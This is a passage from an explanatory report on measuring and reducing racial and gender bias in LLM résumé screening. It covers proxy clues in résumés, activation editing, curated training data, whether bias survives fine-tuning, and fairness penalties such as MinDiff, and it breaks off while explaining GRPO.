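*Small Changes, Big Impact*, the Singapore study whose equal-scores instruction had little effect, tested clues that have less to do with the job. The researchers took 100 nameless résumés written for real job advertisements and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies stereotypical of Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men or women. One Malay man, for example, speaks Malay, practises the martial art silat and helps with crowd control at Friday prayers.

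The models inferred applicants' ethnicity and gender accurately, with F1 scores of 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and 0.911 to 0.980 for gender. The F1 score penalises both missed members of a group and wrong guesses, and equals 1 for perfect classification. The clues worked differently for the two traits, as the table shows for Gemini 3 Flash when the researchers put the sections back one at a time.

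| Sections in the résumé | F1 for gender |
|---|---|
| None of the four | 0.472 |
| Languages | 0.474 |
| Languages and activities | 0.774 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | 0.861 |
| All four | 0.980 |

The languages alone were enough to predict ethnicity. The F1 score was 0.130 without any of the four sections and about 0.97 or higher whenever the languages were included.

These clues also changed which résumés the models favored. Eighteen models compared each résumé with a version that lacked the extra sections, and separately scored every résumé from 1 to 100. When the models were not asked for reasons, the best-placed group won an average of 6.5 percentage points more of its comparisons than the worst-placed group. The share of jobs in which a group's résumé got the top score differed by 6.3 points. Chinese men ranked highest on average in both tests, while Indian and Malay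 applicants generally ranked lowest.

Membership of a robotics club might reflect a candidate's skills, so the researchers repeated the comparison with résumés that differed only in the languages listed. None of the advertisements required a particular language. In all four models, the résumé listing Chinese-associated languages won most often. The gap between the best and worst language groups was 0.8 points for Mistral Small 3.2 and 13.3 points for GPT-5-mini. Some of this preference could reflect an assumption that Mandarin is useful at work in Singapore, which would be a judgement about skills. Because the résumés used deliberately stereotyped clues, the researchers treat the gaps as a sign of vulnerability, not an estimate of how much discrimination real applicants face.

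Deleting the languages line as well may not hide a candidate's ethnicity, because other sections of a résumé can also reveal it. The Singapore study always removed languages last, so it couldn't establish how much the other sections reveal by themselves. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested this with 620 résumés for jobs in Sydney, all of which listed English as the only language. Only a passage about community involvement, activities and interests varied, to suggest an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background. Nine open-weight models identified the intended group 75.7% of the time. They were always right when the clues were explicit, but with the faintest clues the rate ranged from 8.6% to 69.0% depending on the model.

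Recognising a background had little effect on the models' scores, which differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100 between minority and Anglo versions of the résumés. Most of the models shortlisted everyone, so there was no shortlisting gap to measure for them. The résumés met every mandatory requirement, whereas those in Singapore had deliberate weaknesses, and weaker résumés may leave more room for irrelevant details to matter. Chen and Xiao also kept languages constant, while in Singapore differences in languages alone had produced gaps.

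The Sydney study also showed that an audit can make models appear biased by forcing them to choose between two résumés. Under forced choice, the models mostly picked whichever résumé came first, and the selection-rate ratio against Anglo candidates fell to 0.39, less than half the four-fifths threshold. When the models could declare a tie, seven of the nine did so at least 94% of the time, and the apparent bias disappeared. The Singapore comparisons allowed ties and reversed the order of the résumés, so this flaw does not explain the gaps there.

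If redaction software deleted a whole passage only from applicants whose hobbies looked revealing, it could put them at a disadvantage. In the forced choices, models picked résumés with the additional passage over the same résumés without it about 59% to 65% of the time. A vendor that removes a section should therefore remove it from every résumé.

### Editing the model's activations

Activation editing does not require anyone to list the clues in advance. As an LLM reads, it represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, the activation, which every layer of the model updates. A concept such as gender often corresponds roughly to one direction in the space of these lists. *Affine concept editing* finds that direction and moves every activation to the same neutral position along it. Karvonen and Marks apply it to race and gender as follows:

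1. Feed the model texts about people from two groups, such as Black and white people. In each layer, average the activations for each group over all tokens, which gives $r_+$ and $r_-$.
2. Subtract one average from the other and divide each coordinate by its standard deviation $\sigma$, so that coordinates that always vary widely do not dominate (*whitening*). Then scale the result to length 1:

$$d=\frac{r_+-r_-}{\sigma+\epsilon},\qquad u=\frac{d}{\lVert d\rVert}$$

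The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.

3. Write $\langle v,u\rangle$ for the projection of $v$ onto $u$, meaning how far $v$ extends in that direction. Find the midpoint between the two groups' projections:

$$b=\tfrac12\big(\langle r_+,u\rangle+\langle r_-,u\rangle\big)$$

4. While the model reads a résumé, replace every activation $v$, at every token and in every layer, with

$$v'=v-\big(\langle v,u\rangle-b\big)\,u.$$

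To neutralise both race and gender, subtract one such correction for each.

Suppose activations had only two coordinates instead of thousands, the group averages were (3, 2) and (1, 1), and the standard deviations were 1 and 0.5. The difference between the averages, (2, 1), becomes (2, 2) after whitening, so $u$ is (0.71, 0.71). The averages have projections of 3.54 and 1.41 along $u$, with a midpoint of 2.47. An activation of (4, 2) has a projection of 4.24, so the edit moves it back by 1.77 along $u$, to (2.75, 0.75). Its projection is now 2.47, the same as every other edited activation's.

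The edit can leave some information about the group in place. In this example, the two averages move to (2.25, 1.25) and (1.75, 1.75). They are closer together than before, but they still differ because whitening turned $u$ away from the line between them. A later layer could in principle use the remaining difference, so only an audit can establish whether the edit works.

Setting the projection to the midpoint avoids most of the damage caused by the simpler edit of setting it to zero. Zero can be far from any value the model normally produces, and in preliminary tests, zeroing the projection left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

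### Results in realistic hiring prompts

Karvonen and Marks calculated the directions from the short invented scenarios of Tamkin and colleagues, then applied the edit to real résumés with an employer's details in the prompt. The edit carried over to this new material in all four open-weight models. Gaps by race and gender were typically below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5, including with General Motors as the employer and a rule to accept only the top 10%.

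On résumés without names, the edit also reduced the models' preference for candidates from historically Black colleges to low levels, although it used directions learned from other texts. Redacting names can't remove this bias, and redaction software would have to recognise each college as a proxy for race.

The table shows two side effects of the edit. The acceptance rates come from the realistic setting, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

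| Model | Acceptance rate, before and after | Change in MMLU score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 39.7% → 32.9% | −0.1 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 79.6% → 79.3% | −0.5 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 83.1% → 86.7% | −1.1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 53.5% → 67.0% | −3.7 |

In the simple prompts, where there was little bias to correct, the edit changed acceptance rates by at most 1.8 points. Karvonen and Marks attribute the larger shifts in the realistic setting mainly to the correction of bias, but the edit also seems to have made Gemma-3 12B more lenient towards everyone. Its acceptance rate rose by 13.5 points. The largest racial gap in any of the four models was about 11 points, and closing a gap of that size by accepting more white candidates would raise the average by only about 5.5. Closing an equally large gender gap in the same way would bring the total increase to about 11. After a rise like Gemma's,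 a vendor with a limited number of interviews would have to set a new cut-off.

A small MMLU loss is weak evidence that the edited model still judges résumés well. Neither MMLU nor the acceptance rate measures whether the model picks the better candidates. Measuring that would require data on which candidates were qualified.

### Whether an edit carries over to other prompts and models

Two months earlier, an experiment with smaller models had given less encouraging results. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) had Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B decide on invented applicants for universities and jobs, whose names suggested they were Asian, Black, Latino or white. Their "BiasScore" is the standard deviation of the four yes-or-no decisions for each profile, averaged over profiles and multiplied by 100. It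 is 0 if the name never matters and 50 if every profile gets two acceptances and two rejections.

Their method looks for a *subspace*, a set of directions in the model's activations that together carry race. The search procedure copies the part of an activation that lies in a candidate subspace from one applicant's file to another's:

$$H(t)'=P^{\perp}H(t)+P\,H(s)$$

Here $H(t)$ and $H(s)$ are the activations for the two files, $P$ keeps only the part inside the subspace, and $P^{\perp}$ keeps everything else. The procedure adjusts the subspace until copying has the same effect on the decision as swapping the names. For Gemma, the best subspaces matched the effect of a name swap in up to 85% of cases. They had 500 dimensions out of 2,048, while affine concept editing uses a single direction per trait. To remove the bias, Nguyen and Tan replaced each applicant's values in the subspace with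 the average over all races.

| Test on Gemma 2B | BiasScore before | BiasScore after | Change in acceptance rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| University admissions | 13.5 | 5.8 | +5.0 |
| Hiring | 8.6 | 5.3 | +2.3 |
| Admissions subspace applied to hiring | 7.3 | 2.7 | +4.3 |
| Admissions subspace, profile as a bulleted list | 9.5 | 3.1 | −37.2 |
| Admissions subspace, race stated outright | 22.3 | 4.8 | +20.5 |

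The first two rows show reductions of 57% and 38%, and the third suggests that the subspace carried over from admissions to hiring. The apparent improvement for the bulleted list is misleading, because a model that rejects everyone gets a perfect BiasScore. Gemma had accepted about 41% of these applicants, but after the edit it accepted no more than about 5% of any group. When the profile stated the applicant's race, replacing the whole activation with an average over many applicants worked about as well as the edit, so little of the improvement there can be attributed to the subspace.

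In LLaMA, averaging the subspace cut bias in admissions by 32% but did not fix bias in hiring, and no improvement carried over to other settings. Deleting the subspace instead worked well for Gemma's admissions decisions but made the model reject every job applicant. Like the failure of zeroing in Gemma-3, this suggests that setting the subspace to a typical value is safer than removing it.

Several differences could explain why Karvonen and Marks got better results. They used models with 12 to 27 billion parameters instead of 2 or 3 billion, and compared two races instead of four. They also edited every token in every layer, using averages over varied scenarios. Nguyen and Tan edited one layer at the last token, where the model is about to answer, using a subspace fitted to decisions under one prompt. Such a subspace may capture the prompt's format as well as race. No experiment has separated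 these explanations, so a vendor can't assume an edit that worked in one model will work in another.

Later studies of related edits give mixed results, and none repeats the hiring experiments. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) switched off selected internal features of Gemma-2-9B. This reduced stereotypes linking race and gender to professions, and the model could still recognise the groups that names suggest. But in tasks about education, switching off features chosen by the same method increased overall bias. *Fairness Pruning* (2026) reports that zeroing neurons that responded strongly to demographic details had erratic effects, with the bias sometimes changing direction as more neurons were zeroed. The method selected neurons by how strongly they responded, without considering which group the response favoured.

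Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, edited neurons associated with race in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using clinical notes and toxic statements. The edits changed some biased predictions, but substantial bias remained. The paper's analysis also suggests why an edit might miss proxies. The models' internal representations were close to words such as "African" and "black" when a clinical note stated that a patient was Black, but closer to "Haiti" and "Caribbean" when the note only implied this through a language or country. A direction learned from explicit labels may therefore not capture race when it is only implied. The college results are evidence that it sometimes does, but it is unknown whether affine concept editing would also neutralise the languages in the Singapore résumés.

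An edit can also change a model's behaviour while leaving the original information intact. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tests ways to switch the gender represented inside Llama-2-7B. Adding a fixed direction made the model prefer words for the requested gender in 92.6% of cases, but a newly trained classifier could recover the original gender from the edited activations 99.3% of the time, compared with 78.1% for the unedited model. The paper's own method lowered recovery to 63.3%, but information about the person's profession became 6.7 points less accurate. Switching gender is a different task from neutralising it, but both carry the risk that a gap removed in one prompt could return in another that draws on the remaining information.

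### Choosing where to remove the information

Redaction works with any LLM, including closed-weight ones, and can also protect the search stage if the vendor redacts files before computing their embeddings. The protection is certain for the items it deletes, because a model can't respond to text it never receives. Deciding what to delete is difficult. For example, a language an applicant speaks may reveal their background but also qualify them to work with foreign customers.

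Editing the model can address demographic clues that nobody listed for removal, but customers of closed-weight models can't do it. If a pipeline uses one model for search and another for scoring, each would need its own edit and audit. The best results so far cover only Black and white candidates and men and women. A vendor with an open-weight model can combine editing with removing demographic information, as the college experiment in effect did by editing the model on résumés without names.

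Neither method makes group outcomes equal when the files themselves differ. In the example of the 200 applicants, group A would still get 50 interviews and group B 20. Removal can widen a disparity, because many current models favour the groups that employers have historically disadvantaged. Suppose an LLM's preference for names from group B had given that group 30 interviews instead of 20. Redacting the names would close the counterfactual gap but lower the ratio of selection rates from 0.6 to 0.4. The vendor would need to keep a record of group membership where the LLM can't read it to notice this change.

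## Training experiments with curated data

Data curation changes the examples from which a model learns its associations, whereas redaction and activation editing deal with a model that has already learned them. A provider can curate the *pretraining data*, the huge body of general text from which an LLM first learns language. A vendor can curate the *fine-tuning data*, a much smaller set of task examples, such as past applications labelled with their outcomes. Which is worth the effort depends on where a finished model's bias comes from, and researchers have disagreed about that.

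### Filtering, reweighting and swapping

*Filtering* removes examples. A provider might delete web pages that insult an ethnic group, and an employer might drop the past decisions of a manager known to have discriminated. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) warns that filters for toxic language may also disproportionately delete text written in dialect, which would leave the model with fewer examples of how some groups write.

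*Reweighting* keeps every example but changes how much each one counts in training. Kamiran and Calders, in *Data preprocessing techniques*, illustrate it with ten job applications, in which four of the five men succeeded but only two of the five women. An example from group $g$ with recorded outcome $y$ gets the weight

$$W(g,y)=\frac{P(G=g)\,P(Y=y)}{P(G=g,\;Y=y)}.$$

The numerator is the share of the data that this combination would have if group and outcome were unrelated, and the denominator is its actual share. Half the applicants are women, 60% of all applicants succeeded, and successful women make up 20% of the data, so each successful woman gets a weight of $0.5\times0.6/0.2=1.5$. Successful men get 0.75, unsuccessful women 0.67 and unsuccessful men 2. For each sex, the total weights of successful and unsuccessful applicants are then in the ratio 3:2.

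For software that can't use weighted examples, Kamiran and Calders repeat or drop examples until the groups reach the same proportions. They also describe relabelling, which uses a preliminary model to score everyone, then relabels the highest-scoring unsuccessful woman as successful and the lowest-scoring successful man as unsuccessful. In this example, one such exchange equalises the success rates. All these methods use sex only during training, so the finished model can be group-blind.

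*Counterfactual augmentation* adds a copy of each example with the group terms swapped and the label unchanged. If the data contain "She led the data team" with the label "hired", the method adds "He led the data team" with the same label. The ten applications become ten male and ten female versions, with six successes in each group, so sex no longer predicts the outcome.

Neither reweighting nor swapping changes what else the files contain. In the ten applications, all three for jobs in education came from women, and all three failed. Every education application still fails after either treatment, so a model could learn to reject them all and keep rejecting more women than men. Reweighting may also do little when the files themselves differ, as in the example of the 200 applicants. Qualified people from B get a weight of 1.28 and those from A a weight of 0.82. A model whose only input is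 whether a file is strong or weak would then score strong files 0.78 instead of 0.8 and weak files 0.22 instead of 0.2. A cut-off of 0.5 would still select 50 people from A and 20 from B.

### Curating the pretraining data

Full-scale pretraining is too expensive to repeat for every candidate mixture of data, so developers rely on rules of thumb and small experiments, according to *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation*. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) reports one such experiment with a small model and corpus. For every sentence with a gendered term, the researchers added a version with the gender flipped, which made the corpus about 59% larger. The model trained on this larger corpus learned some features of language more slowly but nearly caught up with longer training. Its bias did not grow steadily, as it had on the original corpus.

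To test whether extra text alone could have this effect, the researchers trained another model on a corpus with an equal number of randomly chosen duplicate sentences. It learned just as slowly, but its bias fell only a little, so the benefit came mainly from balance. The benefit appeared again when they repeated the augmented training from different random starting points.

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) found that biases appear early in pretraining and level off through the later stages of training. A provider that starts curating data halfway through training may therefore be too late to prevent them, although the study did not test this.

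### Whether bias survives fine-tuning

A provider's efforts to reduce bias help a vendor only if the effects last through the vendor's own training. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) coined the term *bias transfer hypothesis* for the underlying idea that social biases a model absorbs in pretraining carry over into harmful behaviour on specific tasks after fine-tuning.

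*On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Jin, Barbieri and colleagues, 2020) had given some grounds for optimism about fixing models upstream. The researchers used RoBERTa, a model that classifies text but does not write it. They fine-tuned it on one dataset with a penalty for bias, then on another with no fairness measures. They added the penalty to the training objective and did not change the data. One problem they studied was that hate-speech detectors flag harmless sentences such as "I am a Muslim". The table gives the total gap between the false positive rate for each group term and the overall rate, on 77,000 test sentences. Gab is a social network and Stormfront is a white-supremacist forum.

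| First dataset → second dataset | Second dataset only | Both, no penalty | Both, penalty in first stage | Second only, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of Gab → other half | 21.5 | 17.7 | 10.0 | 4.8 |
| Stormfront → Gab | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 | 4.2 |
| Gab → Stormfront | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 3.8 |

Mitigation in the first stage carried over to the final task. But when the datasets differed, most of the improvement came from training on more hate-speech data, with or without the penalty. Applying the penalty directly to the final task worked far better. In a test of gender stereotypes, the penalty narrowed the gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences from 10.5 to 9.3 points. However, a model that skipped the first stage also had a gap no larger than 9.3 points.

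Steed and colleagues, who also used RoBERTa, changed the pretrained model much more drastically. They added random noise to it, removed gender from its word representations, or replaced it with a version that had no pretraining. They then fine-tuned the model to identify people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies and to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia discussion pages.

The biases after fine-tuning hardly changed. Even after the gender-removal step, the classifier recognised surgeons described as "he" 1.3 times as often as surgeons described as "she". Without pretraining, accuracy on the biographies fell from 86.3% to 80.4%, but the pattern of bias across occupations still correlated with the original at 0.93. For toxic comments, the correlation was lower, at 0.64, and the typical bias shrank modestly, but the largest biases did not.

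A regression linked the gender gap in true positive rates more closely to the fine-tuning data than to upstream bias. A 10% increase in the share of "she" biographies in an occupation was associated with a 6.5% increase in the ratio of women's to men's true positive rates. Reducing upstream bias by as much as the gender-removal step did for nurses was associated with only a 0.5% change in that ratio.

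Steed and colleagues balanced a fine-tuning dataset by dropping biographies until each occupation had equal numbers of "he" and "she", but the model's biases barely changed (a correlation of 0.94 with the original pattern). Deleting comments that mentioned particular groups helped only if the model had no pretraining. The pretrained model rated the single word "gay" as toxic, and it may have learned this from insults on the web even when the word never appeared in the fine-tuning data. Pretraining therefore matters, because it supplies associations that changing how often groups appear in the fine-tuning data doesn't overwrite.

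More thorough cleaning can work. Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated much of this work at Wells Fargo with a similar model, BERT. Balancing the pronouns again failed. They then used BERT's embeddings to find the 75 words in the biographies closest to "he" and "she" and deleted them, which reduced the bias for every occupation. *How Far Can It Go?* (2023) also found that changing the task data improved fairness more than debiasing the model beforehand, and that doing both worked best.

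### Bias after prompting

Many vendors prompt a generative model without fine-tuning it. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz et al., 2025) studied this case with four models from the Mistral, Falcon and Llama families, ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each sentence in the main test mentioned two occupations and a pronoun, and the model had to decide which person the pronoun referred to. Bias towards an occupation was the difference between how often the model chose it for male pronouns and how often it did so for female pronouns.

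Earlier studies had often measured bias in the original model with one test and in the adapted model with another. Sivakumar and colleagues used the same measure for both. They first checked which occupation each model gave a higher probability as a continuation of the text, then asked a multiple-choice question. Across 40 occupations, the two sets of biases had a correlation of at least 0.94 in every model. In a separate question-answering test, the correlation was at least 0.98 for age but as low as 0.42 for nationality.

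A high correlation means that the same occupations lean the same way, but the size of the bias can still change. In Llama 3 70B, the average gap fell from 22.0 to 9.9 points with a plain multiple-choice prompt, while the correlation stayed at 0.94. When the researchers put 100 curated examples that contradicted stereotypes in Llama 3 8B's prompt, with extra examples for the occupations where it was most biased, its gap fell from 27.8 to 15.1 points and the correlation remained at or above 0.90. The researchers make no causal claim and did not change any model's pretraining to see whether its prompted answers improved.

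In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) trained three generative models, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Phi-3, to give "women" and "men" similar probabilities in answers to questions about money and work. They then fine-tuned the models to predict income, employment or credit risk. In 23 of 27 comparisons, these models had smaller gender gaps than models that had skipped the first step, though most of the differences were small. In Llama's income predictions, the gap in positive predictions was 30.3 points, compared with 30.8 without the first step.

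| Study | Model and adaptation | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | RoBERTa, fine-tuned | Final bias with and without earlier mitigation | Part of the reduction lasted |
| Steed and colleagues | RoBERTa, fine-tuned | Final bias after altering the pretrained model | Little change |
| Sivakumar and colleagues | Generative models, prompted | Pattern of bias before and after prompting | Nearly the same pattern |
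| Arzaghi and colleagues | Generative models, fine-tuned | Final bias with and without earlier mitigation | Small reductions in most comparisons |

These results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Fine-tuning on hundreds of thousands of labelled biographies gives a model much new evidence about who works as a surgeon, and that evidence is itself biased. A prompt gives it almost none, so the model relies on what it has already learned. A vendor that only prompts an LLM therefore depends heavily on the model provider's choices, while a vendor that fine-tunes on many past decisions depends more on its own records. None of the four studies involved hiring decisions on full résumés, so this conclusion about vendors is an inference from other tasks.

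### Curated fine-tuning data on six tasks

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, measured what curated fine-tuning data can achieve when the true outcomes are on record. They used three public datasets: census records (does this person earn more than $50,000?), the COMPAS data on reoffending, and credit-card customers who may default. Testing each dataset for two group characteristics, such as sex and race, gave six tasks. They turned every row into a sentence and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B on the full training data, either as it stood or after one of three treatments:

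- *correlation tuning* adjusts the data to weaken the link between group and outcome;
- *LTDD* estimates how far each feature follows group membership and removes that part of it;
- *FairMask* replaces the recorded group with a value predicted from the person's other features.

Li and colleagues measured the gap in selection rates, the gap in true positive rates, and the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, fine-tuning on the treated data reduced these measures by an average of 40% to 41% for GPT-4o-mini and 39% to 45% for Qwen. Accuracy fell by 2.1% for GPT-4o-mini and 2.4% for Qwen, and F1 fell by 5.2% and 6.1%. These averages cover treatments with very different results, as two of the tasks show for GPT-4o-mini.

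| Fine-tuning data | Census, gap by sex (points) | Census, F1 | COMPAS, gap by race (points) | COMPAS, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 16.8 | 0.814 | 43.2 | 0.670 |
| Correlation tuning | 16.1 | 0.815 | 11.7 | 0.664 |
| LTDD | 1.7 | 0.568 | 8.7 | 0.554 |
| FairMask | 13.3 | 0.803 | 20.9 | 0.667 |

The gap here is the difference between groups in the rate of favourable predictions. Correlation tuning removed almost three quarters of the racial gap on COMPAS with almost no loss in predictive performance, but it barely changed the gap in the census data. LTDD nearly closed the census gap between men and women, but did so by making the predictions nearly useless. Its recall, averaged over high and low earners, was 0.574, while a model that gave everyone the same answer would score 0.5 and have no gap.

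The COMPAS results are also relevant to the transfer dispute. Without fine-tuning or examples, GPT-4o-mini had a racial gap of 60.8 points. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced it to 43.2 points, but conventional models with no fairness treatment had a gap of 28.7. Some of GPT-4o-mini's original bias seems to have survived fine-tuning, although the study was not designed to test this.

Li and colleagues mainly compared the fine-tuned LLMs with those conventional models (logistic regression, random forests, support vector machines and small neural networks), which they combined with eight established fairness methods. The LLMs had the better average in 11 of 18 fairness comparisons, but none of these advantages was statistically significant. The LLMs were significantly better in 9 of 24 comparisons of predictive performance. Each fine-tuning run took about an hour and cost about $8.

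The conventional methods had gaps 48% to 60% smaller and accuracy 11% higher than LLMs that saw only 16 labelled examples in the prompt. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-5 or three other stronger models did not change this on the census tasks, but Li and colleagues did not fine-tune the stronger models. They attribute the better LLM results in earlier papers to test sets with equal numbers of each group and outcome. Restoring the natural proportions increased the gap in selection rates by 138% on average.

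An employer whose data already fit in a table therefore has little reason to use an LLM for the sake of fairness. The study does not establish whether the same is true for résumés, where much of the information is in free text that a conventional model can't use directly.

Counterfactual augmentation of task data has produced mixed results. Arzaghi and colleagues added swapped copies of the census records before fine-tuning. For Phi-3, the gender gap in positive predictions fell from 34.2 to 30.9 points and accuracy rose from 80.0% to 82.4%. For Llama, the gap stayed at 30.8 points and accuracy fell by almost a point. On a small German credit dataset, the gap for a simple classifier that used Llama's embeddings fell from 7.9 points to 1.2, but its accuracy dropped from 80.3% to 70.5%.

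### When the labels are past decisions

An employer's records often show whom it hired but not who could do the job. If its managers demanded more of women than of men, some women were wrongly labeled "rejected". Counterfactual augmentation copies that label onto a male version of the same file. The model then treats men and women alike, but by a standard learned from both fair and unfair decisions.

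The example of the 200 applicants shows when this is enough. Suppose again that supervisors credit only half of B's good workers. A model that can infer the group learns to score B's strong candidates 0.4, and a cut-off of 0.5 excludes them. Reweighting raises their score to 0.63 and lowers the score of A's strong candidates to 0.66. Augmentation gives both 0.69, if the swap removes every clue to the group. With either method, B's strong candidates get interviews again. But the weights depend only on how many people in each group were recorded as successful. If B's strong candidates really did succeed only 40% of the time, the weights would be the same and the new score of 0.63 would be too high.

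Accuracy figures can't be used to tell which case applies, because they measure agreement with the same records. If two of Kamiran and Calders's ten applications are relabelled, a model that reproduces the corrected labels perfectly is only 80% accurate on the originals. That 20% drop is not a real loss if the woman deserved the job and the man did not. The 2% drop in accuracy that Li and colleagues found may not be a real loss either.

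### Terms that do not swap cleanly

Swapping works best when only a few words indicate group membership. "He" and "she" are easy to exchange in English, but *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (2026) found that French, Spanish and German profiles needed extensive rewriting, because job titles, adjectives and participles also carry gender. These grammatical changes alone can move a profile's embedding. The rewriting also sometimes introduced errors, so people had to check that the two versions still described the same career.

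Other characteristics are harder to swap. When Arzaghi and colleagues flipped a person's gender, they had to adjust related details to keep the record consistent. For ethnicity there may be no equivalent swap, since a language on a résumé can signal ethnicity but is also a skill. If the vendor swaps only the name, the model can still learn from the remaining proxies, much as BERT learned from words other than pronouns.

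### Pretraining data that buyers cannot see

A vendor that rents a closed-weight model usually can't inspect its pretraining data or find out what the provider filtered out. Open-weight models can have the same problem, since a provider can publish the weights without the data. Even a vendor with full access to the data might not be able to predict how the model treats applicants, because providers train it further after pretraining. Gao and colleagues suggest that this later training first turned a preference for white names into one for Black names and then moved models towards neutrality. But Sivakumar and colleagues found that instruction training left the pattern of occupational stereotypes in Mistral and Falcon almost intact, with correlations of at least 0.98. The two findings concern different biases, and a provider may have worked harder to reduce one than the other.

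The vendor can still run a matched-file audit on the model it buys and repeat it after its own fine-tuning. The second audit is necessary even if the provider has documented its debiasing. When Arzaghi and colleagues fine-tuned their debiased Llama on the German credit data, its gender gap in positive predictions was 11.8 points, compared with 5.0 for the version without debiasing.

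## Training experiments with fairness objectives and preference training

A developer can curate the examples a model learns from, or keep the examples and change the *objective*, the quantity that training is designed to minimise or maximise. A vendor that trains its own scoring model can add a penalty for scoring two groups differently. The provider of a general chatbot is more likely to use preference training, which rewards answers that people or another model rate as better.

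### A fairness penalty in the loss

Training for a yes-or-no task usually minimises *cross-entropy*, which is large when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. Prost, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching*, added a second term, in a framework they call MinDiff. They assume that a positive prediction harms the person, as when software flags a comment as abusive, so their penalty compares the groups' scores among people who should not be flagged. In hiring the positive prediction is the good one. The version in *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime* (2022), which compares people whose true label is positive, fits better:

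$$L=L_{\text{CE}}+\lambda\,D,\qquad D=\text{MMD}\big(\text{scores of qualified people in A},\ \text{scores of qualified people in B}\big)$$

MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures how far apart two sets of scores are. It relies on a *kernel*, a formula that gives two scores a similarity near 1 if they are close and near 0 if they are not:

$$\text{MMD}=\overline{k(a,a')}+\overline{k(b,b')}-2\,\overline{k(a,b)},\qquad k(s,t)=e^{-(s-t)^2/\ell^2}$$

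The bars denote averages over pairs of people, with both from A, both from B, or one from each. Prost and colleagues set $\ell$ to 0.1. If the two sets of scores have the same distribution, MMD is zero and any cut-off selects the same share of qualified people from each group, which is equal opportunity. Xian and colleagues describe variants for other criteria. Matching everyone's scores across the groups aims at statistical parity, and matching the scores of qualified and unqualified people separately aims at equalized odds.

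The number $\lambda$ sets how much prediction error the developer will accept to bring the groups' scores closer. When $\lambda$ is zero, training is ordinary. Prost and colleagues tested a range of values on census data, predicting who earned more than $50,000. With no penalty, the model was 84.5% accurate and its false positive rates for men and women differed by 12 percentage points. The MMD penalty brought the difference below 1 point and kept accuracy above 83%. An older penalty, which only discouraged correlation between score and group, never got the difference below 2 points, and accuracy fell to about 65% as the difference narrowed.

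They also used MinDiff in two large production systems. In one, a classifier, the protected group's false positive rate was 5.22 times the majority's with the correlation penalty and 2.82 times with MMD. MMD greatly reduced the disparity with no loss on the main task, but the remaining gap was still large.

MinDiff needs group labels for only part of the training data and none afterwards, so the finished model can be group-blind. *Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions* (2024), from Google, adapts the loss to LLM decisions by applying it during fine-tuning. A vendor that only prompts a model therefore can't use it. (The comparisons on known outcomes include its results against post-processing.)

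### How a model can reduce the penalty

The example of the 200 applicants shows what can go wrong. Suppose the model's only input is whether a file is strong or weak, and it scores them correctly at 0.8 and 0.2. Of the qualified people, 80% in A have strong files but only 50% in B. Two qualified people from A then have the same score 68% of the time, two from B 50% of the time, and one from each 50% of the time, so

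$$D=0.68+0.50-2(0.50)=0.18.$$

This model can't raise B's scores without also raising A's, because it has no information about group membership. It can eliminate the penalty only by giving strong and weak files the same score. The best single score is 0.41, the share of all 200 who are qualified. Using it for every file raises cross-entropy from 0.50 to 0.68, so this useless constant-score model has the lower total loss once $\lambda$ exceeds about 1.

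Real files contain more than one fact, and a model trained with MinDiff may learn to use features that identify qualified people in B whom it had previously scored too low. It may also learn to use proxies for membership in B. If the files include addresses, the model can lower the penalty by adding points for neighbourhoods where many people from B live. This narrows the group disparity, but two people with identical careers now get different scores because of where they live. MinDiff does not target the counterfactual gap and can widen it. A vendor that wants to remove that gap through training should instead penalise the difference between the model's scores for two matched files.

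Another risk is that a very large model can memorise its training examples and give every qualified person among them a score near 1. The penalty is then close to zero and no longer affects training, although the model may still score new applicants unequally. The vendor therefore has to measure the gap on people who were not in the training data.

### Training on preferences and rewards

Preference training suits a model that writes free text, where there may be no score to match across groups. Developers use three main methods, all of which can train a model to favour less biased answers.

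*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains a model on a fixed set of prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. For a question about who is likely to be good at engineering, the worse answer might repeat a stereotype and the better one might reject it. Training makes the better answer more probable and the worse one less probable. The model generates no answers during training, so it learns only from the contrasts in the dataset.

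In *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), the model generates its own answer and a separate *reward model* scores it. Another network, the critic, estimates what score to expect. Training makes answers that score above this estimate more probable and those that score below it less probable. If the critic's estimates are poor, training becomes erratic.

*Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO) does without the critic. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's reward $r_i$ counts relative to the others:

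$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

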